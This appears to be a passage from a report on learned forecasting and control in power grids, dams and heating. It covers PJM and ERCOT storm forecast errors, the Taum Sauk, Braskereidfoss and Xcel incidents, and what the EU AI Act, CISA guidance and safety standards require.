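The average peak error for January was only 1.87%. Without these four days it would have been about 1.4%, close to April's 1.33% (Smith and Kimmel, *System Operations Report*, 2026). A monthly average would therefore be a poor way to judge how the forecast performs in a storm. Alison Silverstein, a consultant and former adviser to energy regulators, told S&P Global that the misses matter rather than the mean.

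The high forecasts had consequences whose cost is hard to estimate. PJM had to choose gas-fired stations for 24 to 27 January by 09:00 on 23 January, because gas is difficult to buy over a weekend. It also held back about 5,000 MW of oil-fired turbines to save their fuel for the forecast peaks. Over ten days, customers paid $805 million in uplift, which compensates stations whose market income doesn't cover their costs.

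The forecast error can't explain all of that. According to Romero Luna, PJM scheduled stations early because it was uncertain about gas supplies and about whether some stations could start in the cold. This caution seems to have helped. Fuel-related outages peaked at about 1,600 MW in Fern, compared with 9,500 MW in Elliott. Equipment failures also fell, but only from 28,000 MW to 18,000 MW.

### Bad weather forecast or bad load model?

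A load forecast can be wrong because its weather input was wrong or because the model misjudged how people would respond to the weather. Running the same model again with the actual weather separates the two:

F(Ŵ) − L = [F(Ŵ) − F(W)] + [F(W) − L]

where F is the load model, Ŵ is the forecast weather, W is the actual weather and L is the actual load. The first bracket is the part due to the weather forecast, and the second is the part due to the load model.

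PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) supports a rough estimate of the weather error and the load model's error in megawatts, though it doesn't give either figure directly. On 27 January, the effective temperature, which allows for wind, was 6°F warmer than PJM had expected on 22 January. PJM equates a 2°F difference in such cold with about 2,000 MW, so the weather error accounted for roughly 6,000 MW. The analytics company Modo Energy puts the total error that morning at 10,000 MW, which would leave about 4,000 MW for the load model. The day-ahead weather forecast was probably more accurate than the one from 22 January, in which case the load model's share of the day-ahead error was larger.

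Closures probably explain some of the remainder. Schools announced theirs between 22:00 and 05:00, after PJM's 13:00 deadline for publishing its day-ahead forecast. Even with earlier notice, forecasters would struggle to convert a list of closed schools and offices into megawatts, especially now that many people can work from home.

Another company, Enverus, reports that its day-ahead forecasts for 26 to 30 January had an average error of 1.83%, compared with 3.89% for PJM's. Enverus sells forecasts and chose which week to advertise, so this is weak evidence that its model is better in general. The difference suggests that some of PJM's error was avoidable, but it can't show whether better weather data or a better load model was responsible.

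Reports can also differ in how they explain a day's forecast error. Smith and Kimmel attribute the error on 20 January to lower demand after the holiday. PJM's *Markets Report* (2026), which covers a forecast issued earlier in the day, attributes that day's error to warmer weather in a couple of zones. Both could be true, but an engineer deciding whether to retrain the model would need to know how much each contributed.

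### Did the fix for Elliott cause the error in Fern?

PJM may have become wary of low forecasts after Elliott and then overcorrected in Fern. The order of events is consistent with this explanation, and PJM did add a procedure for adjusting forecasts in extreme weather. Modo Energy also notes that grid operators tend to forecast conservatively in severe cold.

The published numbers give little support to this explanation. PJM's record winter day, at about 144,000 MW, plus 2,000 MW for growth in demand and 2,000 MW for colder expected weather, gives an estimate of about 148,000 MW. PJM forecast 147,347 MW, so there is no obvious sign of an extra safety margin. The main error was in the temperature forecast, which changing the load model would not have corrected.

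PJM's forecasts also missed in both directions that winter. The January misses in the *Markets Report* include four days when the forecast was too high and three when it was too low. During a December 2025 cold spell, PJM (2026) recorded lower demand when temperatures were milder than forecast and higher demand on a colder evening. In a May 2026 heat wave, PJM (2026) found that the load forecast's largest error came at the start, when temperatures rose quickly and the weather forecast was wrong. The load forecast performed well at the hottest point. Rapid change may be a bigger problem for these models than heat itself.

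None of this rules out a small upward adjustment. To check, PJM could run both its pre-Elliott and current forecasting processes on the weather forecasts issued before Fern. If the older process produced much lower load forecasts, the fix would be partly responsible.

### ERCOT's upgrade

At ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, a software change more clearly caused an error. On 6 December 2022, less than three weeks before Elliott, ERCOT began using an upgraded version of its main forecasting software. The new version handled holidays differently, and ERCOT's models subtracted the usual holiday drop in demand twice, according to ERCOT (2023).

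The forecasts for 23 and 24 December were obviously too low, so staff switched to backup models from outside suppliers. Those models' forecasts were also too low, though less so. On 21 December, ERCOT forecast a peak of 67,775 MW for the next day, and the actual peak was 73,658 MW.

The software company, Itron, disputes that its product was at fault. Its director of forecasting told S&P Global that, as the company understood it, ERCOT hadn't had time to test the enhancements thoroughly and so chose not to use Itron's forecasts in the storm. Both accounts support testing an upgrade on past holidays before relying on it in December. ERCOT was sensible to switch, but its fallback was weaker in that kind of weather.

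The Texas training data was also distorted by the February 2021 storm. ERCOT cut off millions of customers, so recorded load in the worst cold was far below what people would have used. The highest recorded hourly load was 69,812 MW, while ERCOT later estimated that demand would have reached 76,819 MW without the cuts. A model trained on the uncorrected records could learn that extreme cold reduces demand. Woodfin (2023), in *Review of Winter Storm Elliott*, lists this lack of usable data among the causes of the low forecasts.

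ERCOT had prepared for more demand than its models predicted, so the low forecasts didn't threaten the Texas grid during Winter Storm Elliott. ERCOT's operating reserves never fell below 4,052 MW, well above the 2,300 MW at which it would have declared an emergency.

### Familiar weather, unfamiliar people

Demand can also change without unusual weather, as it did when offices and schools closed in spring 2020. PJM marks the effect of COVID-19 on its chart of April load in the mid-Atlantic states. The chart doesn't include forecast errors, so it isn't evidence of how accurate the models were.

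Such a change is hard for a model to learn. In a hypothetical case, a model forecasts 90,000 MW for a mild weekday morning, but closures reduce the load to 82,000 MW. The weather inputs look normal, so only an alarm on prediction errors would detect the change. If engineers retrain the model a month later on three years of data, the new conditions make up less than 3% of the records. The model will keep predicting something close to the old pattern unless they give recent data more weight.

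Giving the new data more weight creates a problem when people return to work. PJM's training period before Elliott contained only three Christmases, two of them during the pandemic, so its models had just one ordinary Christmas to learn from. PJM doesn't list this among the causes of its errors.

### From a forecast to a controller

A forecast is easier to evaluate than a controller because demand mostly doesn't depend on the prediction. PJM can score its forecast every hour, including during the worst storms, without risking anything. The forecast can affect demand when the operator cuts customers off or asks them to use less, so PJM adds those reductions back before calculating the error.

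Even an accurate forecast record doesn't show how a controller would use the forecast. Being 9,000 MW short can lead to blackouts, while having 9,000 MW too much mainly costs money. If each missing megawatt costs u and each surplus megawatt costs o, the operator should plan for a level of demand that satisfies

P(demand ≤ plan) = u ÷ (u + o)

If a missing megawatt costs 19 times as much as a surplus one, the plan should cover demand 95% of the time. If forecast errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 3,000 MW, this requires a margin of about 4,900 MW above the forecast.

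If the standard deviation were 9,000 MW in storms but the controller had estimated it from ordinary days, the chance of a shortage with the same margin would rise from 5% to 29%. The controller would start too few stations in storms even if the forecast were right on average in both regimes.

The published errors for PJM also don't show how accurate the learned part of its system was on its own, because they measure the final forecast, after people have adjusted it. During Winter Storm Elliott, those adjustments first reduced the error and then increased it. An operator considering automatic control would also need the unadjusted predictions and a record of which power stations the controller would have started in response.

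Elliott and Fern would make a good pair of tests for such a controller. Engineers could give it the forecasts and outage reports that PJM had at each hour, then count both the shortages and the unnecessary starts. A controller that added a large margin in cold weather would do well in Elliott but make PJM's surplus in Fern even larger.

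## What incident reports on automated plants show

Grid operators publish their forecast errors after major storms such as Elliott and Fern, but learned controllers have no comparable public record. Web searches up to early December 2026 found no report of a learned controller causing an accident or outage at a power grid, dam, waterworks or building. The searches covered AI incident collections, dam and grid failures, and complaints about heating in Finnish and Swedish flats. They did not include direct queries of the AI Incident Database or of the database kept by the US Association of State Dam Safety Officials, so they may have missed some cases.

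### The nearest matches

The closest match, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243*, concerns beds. An Amazon Web Services outage on 20 October 2025 reportedly left owners of Eight Sleep beds unable to change the temperature, which a learned model in the cloud normally regulates. The beds stayed at their last settings, and some users reported overheating. The beds had lost their connection to the model and had no adequate local fallback. Faulty output from the model doesn't seem to have been the cause.

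The OECD's incident monitor, which tracks news reports, is hard to use as evidence about automated plants. Two of its entries, *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) and *AI Data Centers Cause Power Grid Instability and Blackout Risks* (2025), concern the electricity that AI uses, not AI that controls equipment. A third, *AI-Based Dam Safety Management System Deployed Across South Korea* (2026), labels a working flood-safety system an "AI incident" because it helps prevent harm. But the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which AI leads to harm. A count of the monitor's infrastructure incidents would therefore include a system that worked.

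Learned heating control is already common enough that tenants could complain about it. M2-Kodit, a Finnish landlord, tells its tenants in *Heating season 2023* (2023) that an AI system adjusts the heating in their flats. In Sweden, a user of similar software told Fastighetstidningen, a property magazine, that he had expected complaints from tenants used to extra warmth, but none came. This is mildly encouraging, but it is a satisfied customer's account rather than an independent check.

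### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence of safety

Many learned controllers only give advice or choose setpoints within limits. If an operator rejects a dangerous proposal, no newspaper or regulator would record it.

The documented operating time is also short. No breach was observed during 2,000 hours in the Chinese server rooms, but if breaches are independent and equally likely in every hour, a rate as high as about one every 28 days can't be ruled out at 95% confidence.

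Many failures never become public. The AI Incident Database relies on people submitting cases. According to a summary by UkrINTEI, a Ukrainian research institute, an OECD paper found that large AI companies track incidents but keep most of the information confidential. A vendor whose controller overheats an office usually has little reason to publish the details, and often no duty to. Even a published report may list a sensor or valve as the cause without mentioning that a learned model was controlling the system.

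The most detailed record therefore comes from conventional automation. As far as the published accounts show, none of the three cases below involved a learned controller.

### Taum Sauk, 2005: conventional automation

The Taum Sauk power station in Missouri pumps water to a mountaintop reservoir at night and generates electricity when the water runs back down. Conventional programmed controllers ran the pumps. The upper reservoir had no spillway. RIZZO, the engineering firm that investigated for the owner, AmerenUE, presumed this was because no river flows into it. Preventing an overflow therefore depended on the level sensors.

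FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) shows how the safety margin shrank. In 2004, AmerenUE lined the reservoir and replaced its sensors and gauge. The old gauge had sunk about a foot with the wall, so AmerenUE believes that a reading of 1,596 feet above sea level had meant an actual level of 1,595. The new gauge was accurate, but the pumps' normal stop level stayed at 1,596 feet. The pumps therefore filled the reservoir a foot higher than before, to within about a foot of the wall's lowest point at 1,596.99 feet.

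The new sensors sat in plastic pipes on the reservoir's inner slope. They calculated the water level from the pressure of the water above them, so a sensor that moved up by a foot would read a foot too low. The mounting had clamps to stop the pipes sliding down the slope but none to stop them moving up. When the fasteners failed, the pipes bowed sideways and lifted the sensors.

| Date in 2005 | Event | Response |
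|---|---|---|
| 25 September | Wind from the remains of Hurricane Rita drove waves over the wall | Staff filled the eroded ground with gravel, added 0.4 feet to the readings and dropped one of three sensors from the average |
| 3–7 October | Staff found the pipes bent and the readings too low | They lowered the final stop level by two feet and checked the water by eye once a week |
| 25 October | AmerenUE finished the design of a stiffer mounting | It planned to install the mounting the following spring |
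| 14 December | The sensors showed 1,593.7 feet when the water was at about 1,597.7 | Pumping stopped at about the time the wall gave way |

The two-foot allowance may have been enough in October, but by December the error had grown to four feet. The reservoir emptied within 25 minutes, and the flood destroyed a park superintendent's home and injured five people.

Two backup probes should have stopped the pumps on contact with water. After false trips, the probes ended up about five and eight inches above the wall's lowest point, so water would overflow before reaching either one. A contractor had also changed the program so that both probes had to stay wet for a minute to stop the pumps, when originally either one was enough. FERC estimates that the water reached the lower probe, but the Missouri regulator's report, as the Southeast Missourian describes it, found that the water touched neither.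 By FERC's estimate, the original logic with a ten-second delay would have stopped the pumps sooner, though not before the overflow began.

On 11 December, the sensors showed the level rising by only 0.17 feet in 20 minutes with both pumps running, when it should have risen by nearly three feet. The software recorded the rate of change but had no alarm for an implausible one. An alarm for large differences between the expected and measured rates could have alerted staff three days before the collapse.

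Comparing the sensors with a second gauge in the pipe to the turbines would have been harder, because the gap between their readings widened as the water warmed in spring and summer, then narrowed in autumn. An alarm on this gap would have needed a different threshold for each season.

The owner also had a reason to keep the reservoir full. Employees told the Associated Press that they filled it as high as possible because each extra foot of water generated profitable power, the Southeast Missourian reported. The station's superintendent told police investigators that he felt pressure from his bosses after he had the level lowered slightly in October.

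The technical remedies were simple: securing the pipes, placing the probes below the wall's lowest point, letting either probe stop the pumps, and testing every program change. AmerenUE had no formal procedure for testing program changes. According to Water Power Magazine, staff of the Missouri Public Service Commission called the breach "entirely avoidable" because the company had known for over two months that the sensors were unreliable. FERC fined the company $15 million without requiring it to admit fault, according to the Hydropower Reform Coalition's *Taum Sauk P-2277*.

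### Braskereidfoss, 2023: conventional automation with manual floodgates

Braskereidfoss is a hydropower dam on the Glomma River in Norway. Operators normally run it remotely from Lillehammer. In August 2023, a conventional regulator moved one gate automatically to hold the water level steady. The three floodgates, which together could pass more than eight times as much water as that gate, opened only when a person commanded them.

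Hafslund Eco Vannkraft's *Investigation of adverse event at Braskereidfoss Dam, Våler Municipality* (2023) includes an investigation by the consultancy DNV. Late on 8 August, during storm Hans, two staff visited the dam, opened a small extra gate by hand and left at about 00:40. By then the automatic gate was fully open. The floodgates were about 20% open, and nobody opened them further during the night.

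The water passed its highest permitted level at about 02:00. At about 05:30, it reached the top of the gate pillars and began to flood the gatehouses, which contained the motors. Staff returned at 06:45 and opened one floodgate slightly before it stopped. At 16:30, the embankment beside the power station failed, but no one was hurt.

The gates could have handled the flood. They could pass about 2,600 cubic metres a second at the highest permitted water level, and the flow at nearby Elverum was about 1,900 at 06:00. DNV found no technical fault that caused the incident. Staff had tested the floodgates successfully that spring, but the tests could not show whether anyone would give the command to open them.

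Several alarms went off during the night, but the operators were dealing with critical situations elsewhere and didn't notice them. One operator may also have thought that staff had stayed at the dam. The operators expected the alarm for critically high water to sound at a little over 163.25 metres above sea level, but it was set at 165 metres, the height of the pillars, so it could not warn of an overflow before one began. The level gauge's reading also stopped rising at 164.76 metres because water was overflowing its measuring tank.

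The company had not planned or trained for a storm that caused serious trouble at many sites at once. The river also rose nearly twice as fast as in a typical spring flood. The company's instructions required staff to be at the dam once the flow reached 1,800 cubic metres a second. The flow at Elverum was 1,617 at midnight and 1,905 at 06:00. If the flow rose steadily, it passed 1,800 at about 04:00, more than three hours after the staff had left.

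Some of the possible backups were missing or flooded. When the company began staffing the operations centre around the clock in 2004 or 2005, it ended its system for alerting an on-call worker at home. Water disabled the emergency generator, which was four metres below the top of the dam. A 1992 report had recommended an independent way to raise the floodgates, but the company had not installed one.

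DNV recommended a system that opens the floodgates automatically if the operators don't act, and suggested sending critical warnings directly to the staff on duty. The company planned to install an emergency regulator, clarify the alarms and hire more operators. NVE, the Norwegian regulator, found that the company had investigated itself thoroughly and shared most of the results with others in the industry. Hafslund Kraft's *Detaljplan for miljø og landskap* (2024) sets out plans to rebuild the dam and power station.

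An alarm could also have sounded when the automatic gate was fully open and the water was still rising. It would have given nearly five hours' warning before water reached the top of the pillars, though it would have helped only if someone had noticed it.

### Colorado, 2022: conventional remote control of thermostats

On a Tuesday in August 2022, the utility Xcel Energy locked about 22,000 Colorado customers out of their thermostats for hours. The customers had joined a voluntary programme that let Xcel adjust their air conditioning when demand was high. According to WPXI, they received $100 for joining and $25 a year. Newser's *On a Hot Day, Utility Takes Control of Thermostats* reports that Xcel attributed the lockout to a power outage in Pueblo, hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning.

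Customers could usually override Xcel's settings, but this time the thermostats displayed an "energy emergency" message and could not be overridden. One customer told Denver7 that his was locked at 78 or 79°F, about 26°C (*Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*). Others reported homes as hot as 88°F (31°C). The reports don't explain the difference, but it shows that checking the setpoint alone would not have protected the occupants.

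The lockout appears to have worked as Xcel intended. The programme had run for six years without one, so customers had agreed to a rule they had never experienced. The emergency rule removed their usual protection, the override, just when they were most likely to want it.

Published accounts don't show whether Xcel later changed the rule. A sensible remedy would end the lock automatically when a home reaches a set temperature and exempt people whose health is at risk from heat. In a separate appeal during a heat wave in August 2025, Xcel asked customers to voluntarily set their thermostats to 78°F or higher (Xcel Energy, 2025).

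### Which lessons apply to learned controllers

A learned controller that relied on the Taum Sauk sensors could have overfilled the reservoir too. An objective that rewarded stored energy would have favored filling the reservoir to the limit, which the staff also had reason to do. The controller's backup would need a separate sensor, and engineers would need to check that sensor's physical position as well as its software settings.

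False alarms are another shared problem. At Taum Sauk, attempts to prevent false trips made the backup ineffective. People could likewise weaken the protections around a learned controller if it handed back control too often. Any change to a trigger should therefore go through the same tests as a change to the model.

The Braskereidfoss incident shows why fallback drills should involve several sites at once. If one company supplies a learned controller to 50 buildings in one city, all 50 controllers might detect unfamiliar conditions in a record heat wave and need the same few engineers to take over. A drill in one building would not reveal that there were too few engineers.

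Repair methods are less likely to carry over to learned controllers. AmerenUE found a mistyped name in its program that had stopped one pump's controls from reading the backup probes, although that pump was already off when the reservoir overflowed. Engineers can correct an error like this and know what has changed. A neural network has no single line that causes it to output a bad setpoint, so engineers would have to replay the incident with a saved copy of the version that was running, retrain the network and test it again.

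These cases can't show whether learned control is safer than conventional control. They are well documented because something went badly wrong, and the reports don't cover plants that ran safely. They also don't show how often a trained policy pursues the wrong goal in a new season. At Braskereidfoss, more automation would probably have helped, but a simple rule to open the gates at a certain water level would have been enough.

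### What an incident report should include

OECD's *AI Incidents* describes the OECD's general framework for reporting AI incidents. For a learned plant controller, engineers elsewhere would also need these details.

| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Regime | Weather, demand, operating mode and how much training data covered them | Shows whether the conditions were new to the model |
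| Authority | Who or what controlled each device, minute by minute | At Braskereidfoss, staff at the dam and in the centre both thought it was under control |
| Model version | An identifier, the training dates and a saved copy | Lets engineers replay the decision |
| Last retest | The date, the conditions covered, the results and any changes since | A test in October may not cover January |
| Objective and limits | The exact reward, limits and recent edits | Separates a poor decision from a poor instruction |
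| Inputs and outputs | Raw readings, proposed actions and the commands carried out | Shows whether the model, a safety filter or the equipment failed |
| Independent measurements | Readings from instruments that the controller didn't use | Taum Sauk's sensors were four feet out |
| Alarms and fallback | What triggered, who noticed, how long the handover took and when staff last practised it | A backup may exist but not work |
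| Earlier warnings | Near misses, overrides and complaints, and who knew about them | AmerenUE did not tell FERC about the September waves until after the collapse |
| Harm | Effects on people, equipment and the environment | A controller can meet its objective while homes overheat |
| Exposure | Hours run in that regime, and the number of similar installations | Allows others to estimate a failure rate |
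| Remedy | What changed, and the test that showed it worked | Others can copy the repair |

Reports should cover near misses as well as accidents. The waves at Taum Sauk did little damage in September, but reporting them then would have given the regulator nearly three months before the December breach to ask why the water was so high.

A company can publish most of these fields without revealing its software. Hafslund Eco Vannkraft blacked out details of its staffing and control system, but the public version still has the water levels, gate positions and most of the timeline. A vendor could similarly publish a model's version number, training dates and test results while keeping its weights private. An independent investigator would still need access to the saved model to check the vendor's explanation.

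## What laws and standards ask operators to prove

Few rules require anyone to show that a learned controller works in every season. The EU AI Act comes closest, since it will require suitable training data and monitoring throughout a system's life. But these requirements don't begin until December 2027 and probably won't apply to most of the controllers described so far. US agencies offer detailed advice on AI in industrial plants, but operators don't have to follow it.

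### When a controller counts as a safety component

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI systems intended as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (European Union, 2024, Annex III).

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. A system used only for performance optimization, efficiency or convenience qualifies only if its failure would endanger health and safety.

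Most learned controllers exist to save energy or money, so that last condition matters a lot. Suppose a European waterworks uses a learned controller to spend less on chemicals, as Drayton Valley does in Canada. The controller is meant for optimization, but a bad dose could make the water unsafe. Under the new wording, it would probably be a safety component unless separate equipment reliably kept a bad dose from reaching customers.

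Draft guidelines from May 2026, before the amendment became law, define high-risk systems more narrowly. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a system is high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure and its operator is a "critical entity" that a national government has designated under a separate EU directive. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at one water company and not at another. Operators don't have to tell vendors whether they are designated, but they can ask for high-risk compliance when they buy a system.

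Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory text, also supports a narrow reading. It describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function. This description fits an extra pressure monitor better than the controller that runs the pumps.

The amended Act could therefore cover the dosing controller even if the draft guidelines do not. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) states that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning. But Jones Day expects authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

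The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a help page for companies, gives examples. The table adds some systems like those in earlier sections, with classifications inferred from the law.

| System | Likely status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI pressure sensor for drinking water | High-risk | Commission example |
| Forecast of electricity demand | Not high-risk | Commission example: other systems handle safety |
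| Forecast of grid imbalances | Not high-risk | Commission example: no direct link to harm |
| Learned chemical dosing | Probably high-risk without independent protection | Inference: failure could make water unsafe |
| Learned control of a hydropower dam's floodgates | Probably high-risk | Inference: failure could flood people downstream |
| Data-centre cooling | Unclear | Inference: optimization is excluded, but overheating can damage property |
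| Cooling in an office or hotel | Not high-risk | Inference: cooling isn't on the list |

The imbalance forecast is a debatable case because the Commission accepts that a bad forecast could affect grid stability. Winter Storm Elliott partly supports the Commission's position, since PJM's forecast error alone wouldn't have caused a shortage.

Grid software that detects anomalies is harder to classify. The Commission treats it as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown, but not when a person checks the anomalies and the software only adds information to their decision. A control room could easily use one program for both. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that human involvement doesn't change a system's classification, so keeping a person in charge isn't a reliable way to avoid the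 high-risk category.

### Which date applies

The date for utilities is 2 December 2027, which Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* also gives. The later date, 2 August 2028, applies to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as gas appliances and pressure equipment. The amendment also largely exempted machinery from the AI Act's direct duties and left it to machinery law.

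Lawmakers postponed the duties because the technical standards and guidelines weren't ready, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

A controller in service on 2 December 2027 stays exempt until someone significantly changes its design. If it is intended for use by public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, which could affect municipal waterworks.

It isn't clear whether retraining ends the exemption. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", meaning one that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance. An exempt controller may never have had an assessment, so there may be no list of planned changes to check the retraining against.

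### What the AI Act will require

The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. A utility that builds its own controller is both. For utility systems, providers assess their own compliance without approval from an outside body.

Article 9 requires providers to manage risk throughout the system's life. They must identify foreseeable risks and, before release, test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. Heat waves and spring thaws are foreseeable, so there is a good argument for testing the system under those conditions. But Article 9 doesn't list conditions to test or set a pass mark.

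Article 10 comes closest to a rule about regimes. Training, validation and test data must be sufficiently representative and must reflect the geographical, contextual and functional setting where the system will run. A controller trained only on Spanish buildings would be hard to defend in a Finnish heating network. It is less clear whether one trained on a single mild Finnish winter would comply, because "representative" could mean typical winters or the full range of winters.

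Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and providers must tell deployers about known circumstances that could reduce either. A provider might formally meet the accuracy requirement by reporting average accuracy over the year, but if it knew that the controller performed badly in severe cold, it would have to disclose that.

The system must also log events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Six months is too short for a seasonal plant. If a heating company deletes January's logs in July, it can't replay them when it prepares for winter in October. The company could argue that it met the minimum, but a regulator could reply that a heating controller's purpose requires keeping logs for at least a full year.

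Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it safely. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Deployers must assign trained people to this work. The Act doesn't set a time within which they must be able to take over, so a utility could provide a stop button and its staff could still act too late to protect a server room that overheats in ten minutes.

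After release, providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, three months before the duties begin. A utility that waits for the template will have at most autumn data when the duties begin, whereas logging from now would also capture most of this winter, next spring and next summer.

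The Act allows controllers that keep learning. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so nightly retraining within tested bounds could be acceptable. Those bounds are hard to define. A plan that only permits nightly weight changes gives no assurance that the controller will work in winter. A better plan would also require each new version to pass the same cold-weather tests as the last one.

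### Advice and binding rules in the United States

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the most relevant US guidance, but it is voluntary. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from the US and six allied countries. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, including building management systems.

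Much of its advice matches the steps in earlier sections, including staged testing, logging, drift monitoring and thresholds for returning to non-AI control. It also advises operators to first ask whether an established method would work. Contracts should let the operator disable AI features and require vendors to disclose signs that the AI can take inappropriate actions.

CISA and its partners also recommend limiting active control without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. This recommendation is stricter than the practice at Google's data centres or in the Chinese server rooms.

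The guidance recommends identifying the states in which an AI system becomes inaccurate, but it doesn't mention seasons or say how much data each state needs. Its worked example, maintenance of an industrial generator, has targets for downtime and cost but none for performance in unusual weather. It also warns that current AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than industrial control.

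NERC develops and enforces mandatory reliability standards for North America's high-voltage grid, as its chief executive, Robb (2026), explained in testimony. Its white papers and guidelines are only advisory.

NERC's cybersecurity standards, known as CIP, apply to computers that monitor or control the grid. According to a commentary on Energy Central, an industry website, nearly all of them predate generative AI and contain nothing for or against AI. FERC (2026) has since approved revisions for virtual machines and other new technologies, effective 26 May 2026. A learned controller on a covered computer must still meet these security rules, but it could comply fully and still perform badly when the season changes.

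One NERC standard, EOP-012, requires evidence for extreme weather, though it covers power stations rather than software. Generator owners calculate a temperature for each unit below which only 0.2% of December, January and February hours since 2000 fell, or about four hours in an average winter. The owner must prepare the unit to run at that temperature, or document a plan or a reason why it can't. No comparable requirement exists for the model that decides when to start the unit. Some dam rules are also seasonal, such as the storage limits in federal water control manuals.

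### Why a changing model fits safety standards poorly

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. Regulators and contracts can require it, although it isn't a law. Engineers first identify the hazards in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances. They then specify safety functions, such as closing a valve at a certain pressure, and give each one a safety integrity level from 1 to 4.

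For a function that runs continuously, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence from operating experience alone would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure. The Chinese server-room trial ran for just over 2,000 hours.

Engineers normally show that software is safe by controlling how people write it, tracing each requirement to a piece of the design and a test, and assessing every later change, rather than by running it for decades. A neural network has no separate piece of code for each requirement. If it retrains every night, engineers must assess 365 changes a year, and no version runs for more than a day. The standard's 2010 edition also advises against using AI to correct faults at any level above the lowest.

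The usual reply is that the learned controller doesn't need certifying if a separate, fixed safety system can shut the plant down when the controller goes wrong. The safety system can have its own sensor and valve, and developers can then change the controller as often as they like. ISO and IEC describe this kind of separation in TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety. The hotel's fixed rules follow the same idea, but limiting how fast a valve moves protects much less than an independent shutdown.

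This works well for hazards that a simple measurement can detect in time, such as high pressure, but less well for a reservoir, because a shutdown can't recover water already released.

The accident rate also depends on how often the safety system is needed, not only on how reliable it is. Suppose the system fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the old controller needed it once in 20 years, an accident would happen about once in 2,000 years. A learned controller that saves energy by running closer to the limit might need it every year, which would raise the accident rate to once in 100 years even though the safety system is unchanged and its certificate is still valid. Operators should therefore count how often the safety system acts under each controller, separately for hot and cold weather.

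### From requirements to evidence

"AI Act" in this table means a duty for high-risk systems, binding on new utility systems from 2 December 2027.

| Requirement | Status | Test or log that would help | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management and testing | AI Act, Article 9 | Held-out seasons, invented extremes and equipment faults | No required regimes or pass mark |
| Representative data | AI Act, Article 10 | Coverage table with hours and separate spells of weather | No minimum for rare conditions |
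| Logging | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Inputs, raw outputs, commands and model version | Six-month minimum can lose last winter |
| Human oversight | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Override log and timed takeovers by every shift | No time limit or required drill |
| Accuracy and robustness | AI Act, Article 15 | Results by temperature and load, compared with a baseline | An average can hide the worst regime |
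| Monitoring after release | AI Act, Article 72 | Drift alarms and a frozen copy of the model | Template not due until September 2027 |
| Incident reports | AI Act, Article 73 | Saved model and minute-by-minute record | Covers serious incidents, not near misses |
| Return to non-AI control | CISA guidance, voluntary | Written triggers and a log of every handover | Operators choose their own thresholds |
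| Reliable safety functions | IEC 61508, where a regulator or contract requires it | Regular tests of the shutdown system and a count of its activations | Doesn't show that the learned controller performs well |

An operator could fill the first gap by borrowing EOP-012's method. A heating company could find the temperature that its city falls below for only about four hours in an average winter, then require every new version of its controller to keep homes warm at that temperature in simulation. A cooling plant could do the same with the hottest hours of summer. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but the company would have to choose it before seeing the results, and a regulator could check it against public weather records.
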